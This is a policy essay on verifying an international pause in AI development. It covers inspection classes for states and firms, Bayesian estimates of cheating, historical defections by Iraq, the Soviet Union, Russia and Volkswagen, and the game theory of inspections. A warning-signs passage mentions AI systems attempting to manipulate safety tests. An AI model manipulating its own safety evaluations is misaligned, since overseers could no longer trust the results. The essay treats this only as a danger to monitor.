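The most familiar proposal divides countries by political system. Amodei would negotiate with democracies first and authoritarian governments last, though he says the order need not be strict. His plan has no inspection classes, but a coalition built in this order would at first include only democracies.

A country's political system is only a rough guide to what its government will do. A free press, independent courts and an opposition in the legislature all make it harder to keep a project secret, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two groups differently. But democracies also run classified programmes, and the American government has considerable power over the companies that a halt would bind. The nuclear precedent does not support the division either, since Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, have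 earned the broader conclusion.

China objects to being left outside. The state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and preserve American dominance. The charge about dominance has some basis in Amodei's essay, where he writes that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want better verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, but they also want to extend the American lead to gain leverage in negotiations. Beijing can fairly ask whether rules from the same people would be meant to improve safety or to keep the United States ahead.

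Sorting by political system also gives China no reason to comply beyond the benefits of the halt itself, because compliance can't change its class. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci adds that a government is unlikely to negotiate after hearing itself called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a failure to control AI would spread across the coalition's borders, so a closed group cannot protect even its own members.

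But an objection to excluding China doesn't rule out inspecting it. If China wants others to judge it on its conduct, it has to let inspectors see that conduct, including at sites it would rather keep private. The fair response would be to apply the same tests to the United States and open American laboratories on the same terms. Washington might find that as hard to accept as Beijing would.

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, members are monitored and outsiders face export controls. Sorting countries by membership is easy to administer and gives states a reason to join. The IAEA also sorts states partly by what they have signed, because a state without the Additional Protocol cannot normally receive the broader conclusion, however well it behaves. Membership is a sensible way to decide what inspectors are allowed to see, but it doesn't show which members are cheating,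 and a member with a million chips may be more dangerous than an outsider with none.

Sorting by verified conduct avoids the main faults of both methods. Every party can improve its class, and others can check the reasons for a decision. An AI company would also value lighter inspection more than a nuclear plant would, since each visit risks exposing the company's methods. That gives parties a good reason to build up a record, whether by complying or by faking compliance.

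The main practical drawback is that parties need time to earn lighter inspection. States have usually needed several years to earn the broader conclusion, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two in total. No party would qualify in a slowdown that short, so a coalition might as well inspect everyone at full strength. Classes based on conduct make sense for a halt that could last a decade or more.

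Wagman argues that the first workable pact should assume no trust between the United States and China, which seems to remove the need for sorting. In her view, the two governments do not have to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, because neither benefits from losing control of it. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing. They would slow or pause specified development work if the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. She thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance is the rational choice.

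Her argument is persuasive about whether the two powers can make an agreement, but it does not settle how to inspect them afterwards. Whether cheating is "sufficiently detectable" depends on how much of a party's territory inspectors can see, and whether it is "sufficiently costly" depends on how much that party wants to win. Both vary by party, so somebody still has to assess each one. Wagman chaired a risk group at a body that does something similar, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental organisation against money laundering that publishes lists of countries with inadequate controls. A country can get off those lists by fixing its controls, whether or not others trust its intentions.

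Treating every party alike has the strong advantage that none can complain of bias. It would also be practical for the two powers that matter most, the United States and China. The IAEA has to limit its inspections because it covers 190 states, but a coalition could keep these two under full inspection for as long as the halt lasted and inspect everyone else less. Membership would then determine what inspectors could see, a party's chips would determine how often they came, and its record would determine whether checks became lighter or heavier.

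### What ten clean inspections prove

A coalition that sorts by conduct needs to know how much a clean record is worth. Suppose there is a probability p that a party is cheating before inspections begin. Each inspection has a probability d of catching a cheat whose violation is somewhere inspectors can look. A share u of the possible cheating is at sites they never see. If honest parties always pass, a cheat passes n inspections in a row with probability

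m = u + (1 − u) × (1 − d)^n.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a party with n clean results is cheating is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 10% probability that a party is cheating, and each inspection catches a cheating party 30% of the time. If inspectors can look everywhere, a cheating party has a 0.7^10 chance of passing ten inspections, or about 2.8%. After ten passes, the probability that the party is cheating falls to 0.0028/0.9028, or 0.3%. If there is a 50% chance that any cheating is at sites inspectors never see, a cheating party passes all ten inspections 51.4% of the time, and the probability falls only to 0.0514/0.9514, or 5.4%.

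| Clean inspections | Inspectors can look everywhere | A tenth of possible cheating is out of sight | Half of possible cheating is out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

In the last column, ten more inspections after the first ten barely lower the probability that the party is cheating. The inspectors have already ruled out most of the cheating they could have found, and more visits to the same sites cannot rule out the rest. Searching for hidden sites is far more useful. If the coalition adds three independent searches, each with a 30% chance of finding a hidden site that exists, and all three find nothing, the probability falls from 5.4% to 2.0%. Searches that good may not be possible under a strict ban because, as explained earlier,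 a hidden site could be very small.

The calculation also assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching a cheat. If inspectors follow the same routine each time, a party that has found a way around it will pass every time. In the worst case, ten identical inspections reveal no more than one would, and the probability is still 7.2%. Varying the method can therefore help more than adding inspections.

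The same arithmetic applies to the dispute over political systems. Suppose one member of the coalition insists that an authoritarian state has a 20% chance of cheating and a democracy only 5%. If inspectors can look everywhere, ten clean results reduce those estimates to 0.7% and 0.15%, and the disagreement hardly matters. If inspectors can't see half of the possible cheating, the same ten results reduce them only to 11.4% and 2.6%. People who disagree about China's intentions could therefore settle much of their argument by giving inspectors access to more places rather than repeating inspections of the same ones.

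Clean results also go out of date. Suppose the coalition stops inspecting a party once the probability that it is cheating has fallen to 0.3%, and in each year after that an honest party has a 3% chance of starting to cheat. After three years the probability is back to 9%, nearly where it began. The 3% is only an illustration, but at any rate above zero, a record loses value if nobody adds to it.

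All these inputs are guesses. No coalition has inspected an AI halt, so nobody knows the value of d, and u is even harder to estimate because it describes what inspectors have not seen. The formula is most useful for showing which guess matters, and once a party has passed several inspections, that is nearly always u.

### When to move a party up

Every party with enough chips for a banned run, including the United States and China, should start in the strictest class. A party's conduct before joining can raise or lower the starting estimate of its trustworthiness, but should not exempt it from the first round of inspections. An exemption would invite complaints of bias before the halt began.

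Promotion should depend on how much inspectors can see as well as on how many inspections a party has passed. Suppose the coalition wants the probability of cheating to be below 1% before it relaxes any checks. With the 10% starting estimate, seven clean inspections are enough if inspectors can look everywhere, but no number is enough if more than about 9% of the possible cheating is out of their sight. A party that wants promotion then has to open more places to inspectors or help search for hidden ones. This gives it a reason to offer access that the agreement does not require.

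A large country would find that standard very hard to meet under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a hidden site might need only 80 chips. Even honest parties might therefore stay in the strictest class. The coalition should admit this when it sets the limit, because a government that expects to earn lighter treatment and never gets it will have a legitimate grievance.

The inspections should also cover a period when cheating would have been worthwhile. Seven clean results in the first six months show little if the party's best chips were still in transit to monitored sites. The coalition could require at least two years of results from inspections done at unpredictable times and by more than one method. Two years is a judgment, somewhat shorter than nuclear practice because AI changes faster.

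Promotion should relax only the checks that the evidence has made less necessary. The IAEA, for example, checks spent fuel less often in countries where it considers a hidden reprocessing plant unlikely. Similarly, someone who removes chips from a monitored site needs another building with power and cooling in which to use them, so inspectors can count the chips less often if searches have made it unlikely that such a building exists. But a hidden computer room is much easier to build than a hidden reprocessing plant, so the coalition should relax the counts less than the IAEA relaxes its spent-fuel checks. A party could also break the rules using chips that never leave a declared site, so even a party in the lightest class would need some inspection, including checks on what its declared chips are doing.

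A promotion should last one year, as the broader conclusion does. The coalition would then have to find positive reasons each year to keep inspections light. If promotions were permanent, officials would have to accuse a party to end one, and they might put that off too long.

### When to move a party down

Events such as a refusal to admit inspectors, a broken seal, missing chips or a question left unanswered past its deadline should automatically bring heavier inspection, before anyone knows the explanation. If the MIRI draft's Executive Council had to approve each change of class, the United States or China could veto its own demotion.

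The rules should not treat heavier inspection as a finding of guilt. Cooley and Moran distinguish states that cannot meet their obligations, perhaps because they lack staff or legal authority, from states that are unwilling to. When a state cooperates poorly, the IAEA first works with it to improve, often through training. If the state is unwilling to improve, the director general may report it to the agency's board. In either case, inspectors may have to do more checks until cooperation becomes acceptable.

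When inspectors cannot verify something, the reason matters. In both Ukraine and Iran, they could not verify some declared material for 2025. The EU attributes the gap in Ukraine to conditions outside the country's control and the gap in Iran to its persistent lack of cooperation. If a coalition lost sight of a party's chips during an earthquake or a war, it would still need to inspect more heavily until it found them again, but it would have no reason to think worse of the party.

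Inspecting one party closely can take up a large share of an agency's effort. Iran received 432 inspections in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, while the IAEA had made only about 3,000 field verifications worldwide the year before. A coalition should keep some inspectors in reserve so that it can move a party into a stricter class without neglecting another.

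How far an alarm should lower a party's class depends on where it comes from. The earlier example of a party with ten clean inspections and half of the possible cheating out of sight had a 5.4% probability of cheating. If any check raises an alarm for 30% of the violations it is designed to find, and for 2% of parties without such a violation, an alarm at a site already inspected ten times raises that probability only to 7.3%, because earlier visits would probably have found a real violation there. An alarm from a search for hidden sites raises it to about 45%. An inspectorate that weighted both alarms equally would waste effort on familiar sites and react too slowly to newly discovered ones.

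A party can also need more inspection because it has become more capable. If it doubles its stock of chips, it can complete a banned run in half the time, so inspectors should visit more often. The coalition should announce this as a change in inspection frequency rather than a demotion, because parties that expect disgrace for reporting new chips have a reason not to report them.

Firms need their own inspection classes, separate from those of states, because a firm may deceive an honest government. A national regulator's inspections are useful evidence about a firm but much weaker evidence about the state, because, as Cooley and Moran note, inspectors have to assume that a state's own authority is complicit in anything the state does. Foreign inspectors should therefore ease inspections of a firm with an excellent record only if its state has also earned lighter inspection. This is hard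 on a careful firm with an unreliable government, but it is needed because the government could order the firm to cheat.

### What the record has to contain

To support these decisions, the record has to let someone reading it years later work out what each result ruled out, and recalculate if a method turns out to be weaker than inspectors had thought. A list of passes and failures doesn't contain enough information for this.

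| Entry in the record | Why the coalition needs it |
|---|---|
| Sites, chips and activities examined, and those that inspectors could not see | Shows how much possible cheating is out of sight |
| Method used, with its tested detection and false-alarm rates | Shows how much a clean result or an alarm is worth |
| Notice given, and time from arrival to entry | A clean result after a week's warning is weaker evidence |
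| Searches for undeclared sites, including those that found nothing | Provides the main evidence about hidden chips |
| Questions asked, time taken to answer, and questions still open | Shows how well the party cooperates |
| Refusals and delays, with the party's explanation | Helps to separate inability from unwillingness |
| Errors that the party found and reported itself | Lets inspectors treat corrected mistakes differently from concealed ones |
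| Changes in chips, sites, laws and leadership | Shows when older results have stopped being a good guide |

Several of these entries come from Cooley and Moran's list for assessing cooperation, which includes timely and correct reports, quick visas for inspectors, access to sites and records, and answers to questions about anomalies. They suggest a state could acknowledge a question within a month and say when it will answer. A halt would need a shorter deadline, because a large hidden site could finish a banned run in that time.

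They count only what a state is obliged to do, so signing the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, does not count as cooperation. A coalition should follow the same rule and keep voluntary gestures out of the compliance record, where a party might use them to make up for missing answers. Voluntary access is different if it lets inspectors see more, because the inspections produce their own evidence.

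The record also has to be hard to alter. Cooley and Moran describe a "mailbox", a physical or electronic system that timestamps each declaration and does not let the operator change or retrieve it. Inspectors can arrive without warning and compare the site with the latest deposit. Under a halt, a data centre could deposit a list of its planned workloads each day. Because the operator would not know when inspectors were coming, it would have to keep every deposit accurate.

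Each party should be able to read its own record, correct factual errors and add a reply. It should also receive written reasons for any change of class, citing rules that the coalition agreed beforehand. Other parties need to see enough to check that the inspectorate treats similar cases the same way, though site plans and technical secrets can stay confidential. If American and Chinese laboratories give the same answers at the same speed but end up in different classes, both governments should be able to find out why.

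## Guard against defection by a party judged reliable

A party that has earned the lightest inspection class may still break the halt. It may have been hiding something all along, or been honest until it had a better reason to cheat. The four cases below illustrate how trusted parties defect, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because they were all discovered. Known violations are fairly rare in nuclear safeguards. The Belfer Center discusses five violators, from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2007, among about 180 states under comprehensive inspection.

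### Iraq passed its inspections until 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* describes the routine before the 1991 Gulf War. A single inspector came twice a year, on dates announced long in advance, and spent at most two days at Tuwaitha, a large nuclear site outside Baghdad. Iraq could veto inspectors and usually refused visas to anyone without a Soviet or East European passport. Every year the agency reported no sign of diversion.

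Iraq was meanwhile learning to enrich uranium, mostly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, who both inspected Iraq after the war, estimate that the whole effort involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked it because they thought no modern state would bother using it.

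Some governments did suspect Iraq. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg said that Britain had raised concerns about a secret programme several times before the war. Yet Hansard (1990) records him telling Parliament in December 1990 that inspectors could account for all of Iraq's safeguarded material. A week later, Hansard shows, he declined to ask how reliable that finding was because the government had confidence in the IAEA's procedures.

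The finding was probably correct, but it was not reassuring. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) recounts that in August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to take the safeguarded uranium and build a bomb within six months. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* adds that Iraq intended to divert the material, about 26 kilograms, after the routine inspection that November. Inspections were usually six months apart. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991, when it was already several months behind schedule.

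The secret programme was discovered only after Iraq had lost the war. A defector described the enrichment project, and inspectors with new powers chased the equipment around the country. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, denied that the inspection system had failed. He argued that American intelligence had missed the programme too, and that inspectors need to know where to look. One of his own inspectors, Leslie Thorne, replied that nobody had designed the system to find secret programmes. Thorne seems to have been right. Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that governments had assumed treaty members would keep their pledges, so they asked the agency to check only what members declared.

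### The Soviet Union broke a treaty it helped to write

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the depositaries (the states that keep the official documents) of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1975, the Soviet Union said it had no biological weapons. Nobody could check this claim, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed verification from the British draft, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

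Soviet leaders had by then secretly decided to expand their biological weapons programme using genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1972. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories working under civilian cover.

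The civilian institutes used two cover stories. They told neighbours that they did ordinary research, and insiders that they worked on defence against biological attack. At Vector, a virus research institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know the truth. Random interviews could have missed all 30, and any of them who were interviewed might have lied.

The best clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. Moscow blamed tainted meat. A declassified CIA document notes that about two-thirds of the casualties were male and that no household had more than one case, which suggests an accident at work more than contaminated food. But the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, called the Soviet account plausible in 1988. The National Security Archive suggests that he doubted American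 intelligence partly because its earlier accusations about toxins in Southeast Asia had not held up. Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. His team's study, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the military site.

Defectors revealed the size of the programme in 1989 and 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention. Zilinskas reports that Russian officials have since gone back to calling it purely defensive. Russia also denies that it now has or is developing biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

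### Russia's certified stockpile and the Salisbury poisoning

On 27 September 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced that Russia had destroyed all 39,967 tonnes of its chemical weapons, work that OPCW inspectors had verified at seven sites. Its director-general praised "the verified destruction of Russia's chemical weapons programme" (OPCW (2017)). His deputy, speaking the same day, referred more carefully to the stockpiles that Russia had declared (Rao (2017), *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility*). Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country had disposed of all its stockpiles, according to DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017).

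Just over five months later, in March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin had authorised the attack, but Russia denies any involvement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, the US State Department says that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme and used it against the Skripals and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

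The inspectors did their job, which was to watch Russia destroy the chemical weapons it had declared. But an assassination takes only a tiny amount of poison, so a record of destroying 40,000 tonnes does almost nothing to show that a state kept no small laboratory. In February 2026, Stricker (2026) was still calling for inspections at suspect Russian sites.

### Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

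Volkswagen marketed its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and Green Car Journal named a diesel Jetta its 2009 Green Car of the Year. The cars passed the official emissions test, which followed a fixed pattern of speeds in a laboratory. Software in the cars detected the pattern and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

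Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this by accident. A nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads, hoping to show Europeans how clean American diesels were. The researchers published their puzzling results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the fraud in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

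Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Who knew about the software is still partly disputed. The head of its American business first blamed a couple of software engineers, but a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in 2025. Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies wrongdoing.

The routine checks did not find the violation in any of these cases. The violations were exposed through defectors, a war, a poisoning and inquiries by academics. The existing checks were mostly accurate about what they measured, but each party knew exactly what was being measured and cheated elsewhere.

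### Why trusted parties defect

A coalition that discovers such a defection will want to know why it happened, because different causes call for different precautions. The table lists four causes.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The party was never reliable | Orders, purchases or buildings that predate its first inspection | Search for hidden sites before easing any checks |
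| It built a reputation in order to spend it | Real compliance at first, alongside preparations that have no lawful use, then a violation soon after checks ease | Keep a minimum level of inspection in every class |
| Its government, owners or stakes changed | No preparations before a datable event, such as a coup, a takeover or a rival's breach | Return to full inspection after such an event |
| A faction or employee acted without the leaders | Orders and budgets that stop below the top, and leaders who open the records once they find out | Let staff report to outsiders in safety |

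The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a party that was never reliable, because it decided to expand its programme before the treaty took effect. Iraq is harder to classify. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran its nuclear programme, told inspectors that Iraq had followed the rules until Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and that the secret enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. That would make it a case of changed stakes. But Albright traces Iraq's interest in plutonium for weapons to the 1970s, and Davis and Kay say that its real intentions for the reactor remain unknown. Iraq's plan to seize the safeguarded uranium is a better example, because Iraq seems to have left most of that uranium alone for years, until it invaded Kuwait and expected a war.

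Leaders often say that subordinates deceived them, and sometimes this is true. CISSM describes a 1990 memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev that disclosed the biological weapons programme but mixed in disinformation. Yeltsin said that his own experts had done everything possible to keep the truth from him. But Gorbachev told Western leaders that he had no such weapons even after learning that he did, and Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials responsible but never did.

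A leader's surprise is therefore weak evidence, and what happens in the following weeks is much better evidence. Leaders deceived by a faction have good reason to let outsiders in, because they need the facts too. But they may fail if the faction is stronger than they are, and a government that cannot control its own laboratories is nearly as dangerous to a coalition as one that is lying. By 1994, for example, the Russian military was reversing whatever Russian diplomats had agreed with their American and British counterparts about inspections.

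The size of a violation also helps show whether a party's leaders knew about it. Leaders could hardly overlook a programme with 7,000 scientists, but a few employees could run the few hundred chips needed to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP. A coalition should therefore take the possibility of a rogue team seriously under such a ban, though it would be an implausible excuse under a ban at 10^27 FLOP.

Most of this evidence becomes available only after the violation. Beforehand, a change of government or ownership is usually public, and a thorough search might find a programme that predates the halt. But a party that plans to exploit its reputation for reliability may leave nothing to find, because it behaves as an honest party would until it defects.

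### How a reputation can be worth spending

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel considers someone who relies on an adviser without knowing whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy gives good advice while little is at stake, because the first lie to be discovered ends its influence, and it lies when a lie is worth more than future influence. Good advice makes it more likely that the adviser is a friend, but good advice on small matters is weaker evidence than it seems, because an enemy would have given it too.

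David Kreps and Robert Wilson show in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) how long such an act can last. A chain store faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to enter one of its markets. Fighting a rival with a price war costs an ordinary store more than sharing the market, but there is a small chance that this store is tough and prefers to fight. An ordinary store gains by pretending to be tough because this keeps later rivals away. Suppose each rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. With 20 rivals and a 10% chance that the store is tough, the first 17 stay out. The pretence stops being convincing when three markets remain, because the store then has too little future business to protect.

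The comparison with a halt is loose, because the store's reputation deters rivals while a party's reputation leads to lighter inspection. But two features carry over. Seventeen quiet periods are very weak evidence of how the store would behave in the last three, and the pretence fails near the end, when there is little future business to protect. A halt with a fixed end date would have this second weakness. Sytsma and Moon's model suggests that a halt would also have it if its members came to believe that AGI was close.

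When a coalition moves parties with good records to lighter inspection, it gives them a stronger incentive to comply at first and cheat later. Suppose a party gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. Under strict inspection, with a 30% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, so the party complies. Under light inspection, with a 10% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5. Even if the party values a gain 10% less for each year it has to wait, cheating after five years of compliance is worth about 0.3 to it today.

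### The least inspection that deters cheating

The remedy is a minimum that applies in every class. Let b be what a party gains from cheating undetected, c what it loses if caught, and d the detection probability, with compliance counting as 0. Cheating is then worth (1 − d) × b − d × c on average. It does not pay when

d ≥ b/(b + c).

With b at 1 and c at 4, the minimum chance of detection is 1/5, or 20%. If each inspection catches a violation 30% of the time, the chance of an inspection in any period must be at least 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. A period is roughly the time a violation takes. The next table gives the result for other values.

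| Gain if undetected (b) | Loss if caught (c) | Minimum detection probability | Inspections needed, if each catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | One period in three |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | Two periods in three |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | One every period, and a second in about one period in six |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | Two in nearly every period |

The formula does not include the party's reputation. A coalition may be 99% sure that a party is honest, but the minimum is there for the 1% chance that it is not, and a cheat with an excellent record makes the same calculation as one with a poor record. The coalition can still use reputation to decide where to spend effort above the minimum.

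It would be safer to leave reputation out of c. A trusted party does have more to lose to some extent, since if caught cheating it would lose its light class along with everything else, and counting that loss would raise c and lower the minimum. But Downs and Jones's argument that powerful states suffer least from a broken promise applies here, and the coalition would be guessing at a number that the party knows better.

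The formula depends on what the party expects, which may differ from what will happen. Volkswagen's cheating eventually cost it more than €30 billion. But in 1974 it had paid only $120,000 to settle an American complaint about devices that switched off pollution controls, and its engineers knew how to beat the test. Even a huge penalty will not deter a party that expects almost no chance of being caught, or that doesn't believe the penalty will be imposed. The Belfer Center says that deterrence under nuclear safeguards depends on governments' willingness to enforce the rules as well as on inspectors.

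False accusations raise the minimum d because they make compliance less rewarding. If an honest party has a probability a of being wrongly punished, with the same loss c, compliance is worth −a × c, and the condition becomes d ≥ (b + a × c)/(b + c). With a at 5%, the minimum in the main example rises from 20% to 24%. A very sensitive alarm that often accuses honest parties would therefore lose some of its deterrent effect.

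The values of b and c also change over time. The earlier model of a race between two powers gives a rough idea of b, which grows if a party comes to think that victory is near or more valuable. If b rises from 1 to 4 while c stays at 4, the minimum rises from 20% to 50%, even though the party's record is unchanged. The coalition should therefore recalculate the minimum every year and after any event that could change b or c.

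A cheat will pick the least guarded route, so every route has to meet the minimum separately. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, 80 hidden chips could be enough to cheat, and no known search is certain to reach 20%. The coalition would then have to raise c, for example with heavier penalties, or rely on the party's restraint.

### Publish the odds and hide the dates

The formula gives the required probability of an inspection. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, are used to work out when to inspect. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed an early one in 1962. In his game, the inspectors have fewer visits than there are periods, the party can violate the agreement once, and a visit during the period of the violation always detects it.

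Suppose inspectors can make only one visit across two periods, and missing a violation is as bad for them as catching one is good. Their best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third and otherwise in the second. They favour the second period because a party that has seen the only visit can cheat safely afterwards. Iraq's plan for the uranium relied on the same reasoning, since the inspectors would come in November and nobody would return for months.

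*Inspection Games* (2002), by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, surveys this field. One of the most useful results is that a party's best choice is to comply if it knows the inspectors have bound themselves in advance to a high enough probability of inspection. If the inspectors decide afresh each time, complete compliance cannot last. Once everyone complies, inspections look like a waste of money, the inspectors cut back, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

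This suggests writing the minimum into the agreement, with a budget that members cannot quietly reduce after several good years. The probability of inspection should be public and the dates secret. A lottery could choose the dates, using a method the party can audit afterwards to check that the inspectorate neither harassed it nor went easy on another party.

### What every class should keep

Random visits are the most important safeguard to keep. At a two-thirds chance each month, a site would get eight visits a year on average. Inspectors should give as little notice as possible. Davis and Kay report that their early inspection attempts in Iraq, with at least six hours' notice, all failed because of deception or refused access. In June 1991 they arrived at a military compound with no notice. Guards kept them out, but from a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leaving at the back. Colleagues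 drove around the site and photographed the convoy.

Surprise visits are expensive because inspectors have to be on call. Honest parties also lose some secrecy, since a company cannot put sensitive work away before the inspectors arrive. Surprise visits still seem worthwhile, because a visit that a cheating party can predict may have almost no chance of catching it. The coalition can reduce the loss of secrecy by limiting what inspectors may copy, without giving the company more warning.

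Inspectors should also vary their methods between visits. Volkswagen passed the same emissions test for years, and one drive on an ordinary road was more informative than all of those results. In a data centre, inspectors could bring their own power meter or replay a stretch of training chosen that day.

Limits on idle capacity make a banned training run take longer, so random visits are more likely to catch it. Suppose visits come at random moments, once a month on average, and each has a 30% chance of catching a banned run in progress. The chance of catching a run that lasts T days is 1 − e^(−0.3 × T/30). The table applies this formula to a ban at 10^24 FLOP, assuming chips run at half of peak speed.

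| Idle H100s that the party could use | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 21% |
| 2,300 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 2% |

With b at 1 and c at 4, monthly visits deter cheating only if the party has no more than about 1,000 idle chips. For a ban at 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be about 10,000. The calculation assumes that a completed run leaves no trace. That is somewhat pessimistic, but deleting a log is much easier than cleaning uranium dust out of a building. The IAEA caught some of Iraq's work by finding such dust.

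A cap on idle chips would burden honest operators, who keep spare chips for breakdowns and busy hours. Inspectors could seal the surplus and unseal it on request, but a company whose demand jumped overnight would have to wait for them. The cap should therefore count only chips that are switched on or could be within hours. Operators could also run more spare chips if they accepted continuous power monitoring, which does not depend on when inspectors visit. The cap does not replace checks on what the busy chips are doing, because a party might disguise a banned run as permitted work.

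Inspectors who visit the same laboratory for years may make friends there, hope for a job or stop noticing what has become familiar. Rotating them guards against this. The inspectorate should choose the inspectors, since Iraq's control over visas shows the risk of letting the inspected party choose.

But rotating inspectors also loses knowledge. When most of the IAEA's Iraq team left at the end of 1993, only its leader stayed, and Baute recalls that newcomers had to rebuild what the team had known. A new inspector may not notice that a corridor is shorter than it was last year. Replacing a third of each team every year would be a reasonable compromise. Nobody would stay at one site for more than three years, and two-thirds of the team would always know the site.

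## Respond to a suspected violation and decide whether trust can be restored

Most alarms under a halt will probably have innocent causes, such as a faulty meter or a late report. The coalition has to identify the real violations quickly, since a guilty party that is wrongly cleared may finish a banned model before anyone looks again, but falsely accusing a compliant party gives it a reason to leave.

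### From an anomaly to a finding

Suppose a data centre uses more electricity overnight than its declared work should need. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful.

If the answer was unconvincing, inspectors would look harder at that site or company, for instance by replaying more of its declared work. The IAEA sometimes does the equivalent by having a nuclear facility's whole inventory re-established, which is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records. Inspectors could then ask for more revealing evidence, such as detailed results from an automated test that normally reports only "compliant" or "not compliant". As a last resort, foreign inspectors could read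 the code. In an extreme case, the coalition could demand that the party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

How sure the coalition needs to be depends on the response. Let C be the harm a response does if the party is innocent, H the harm it prevents if the party is guilty, and p the probability of guilt. The response is better than doing nothing when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

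p > C/(C + H).

The values below are only illustrations, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Harm if innocent (C) | Harm prevented if guilty (H) | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Challenge inspection | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Temporary shutdown of the site | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Sanctions or loss of chips | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Military strike | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

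In the earlier example of a party with ten clean inspections, the probability of cheating was 7.3% after an alarm at a familiar site and about 45% after an alarm from a search for hidden sites. On these values, the alarm at the familiar site justifies a challenge inspection. The alarm from the search justifies both a challenge inspection and a temporary shutdown, but not sanctions.

Suppose a challenge inspection finds proof 70% of the time if the party is guilty, and appears to find it 2% of the time if the party is innocent. If the probability of guilt was 45% before the inspection, apparent proof raises it to 97%. A clean inspection lowers it only to 20%, so the coalition would have reason to keep the site shut a little longer while it searched elsewhere.

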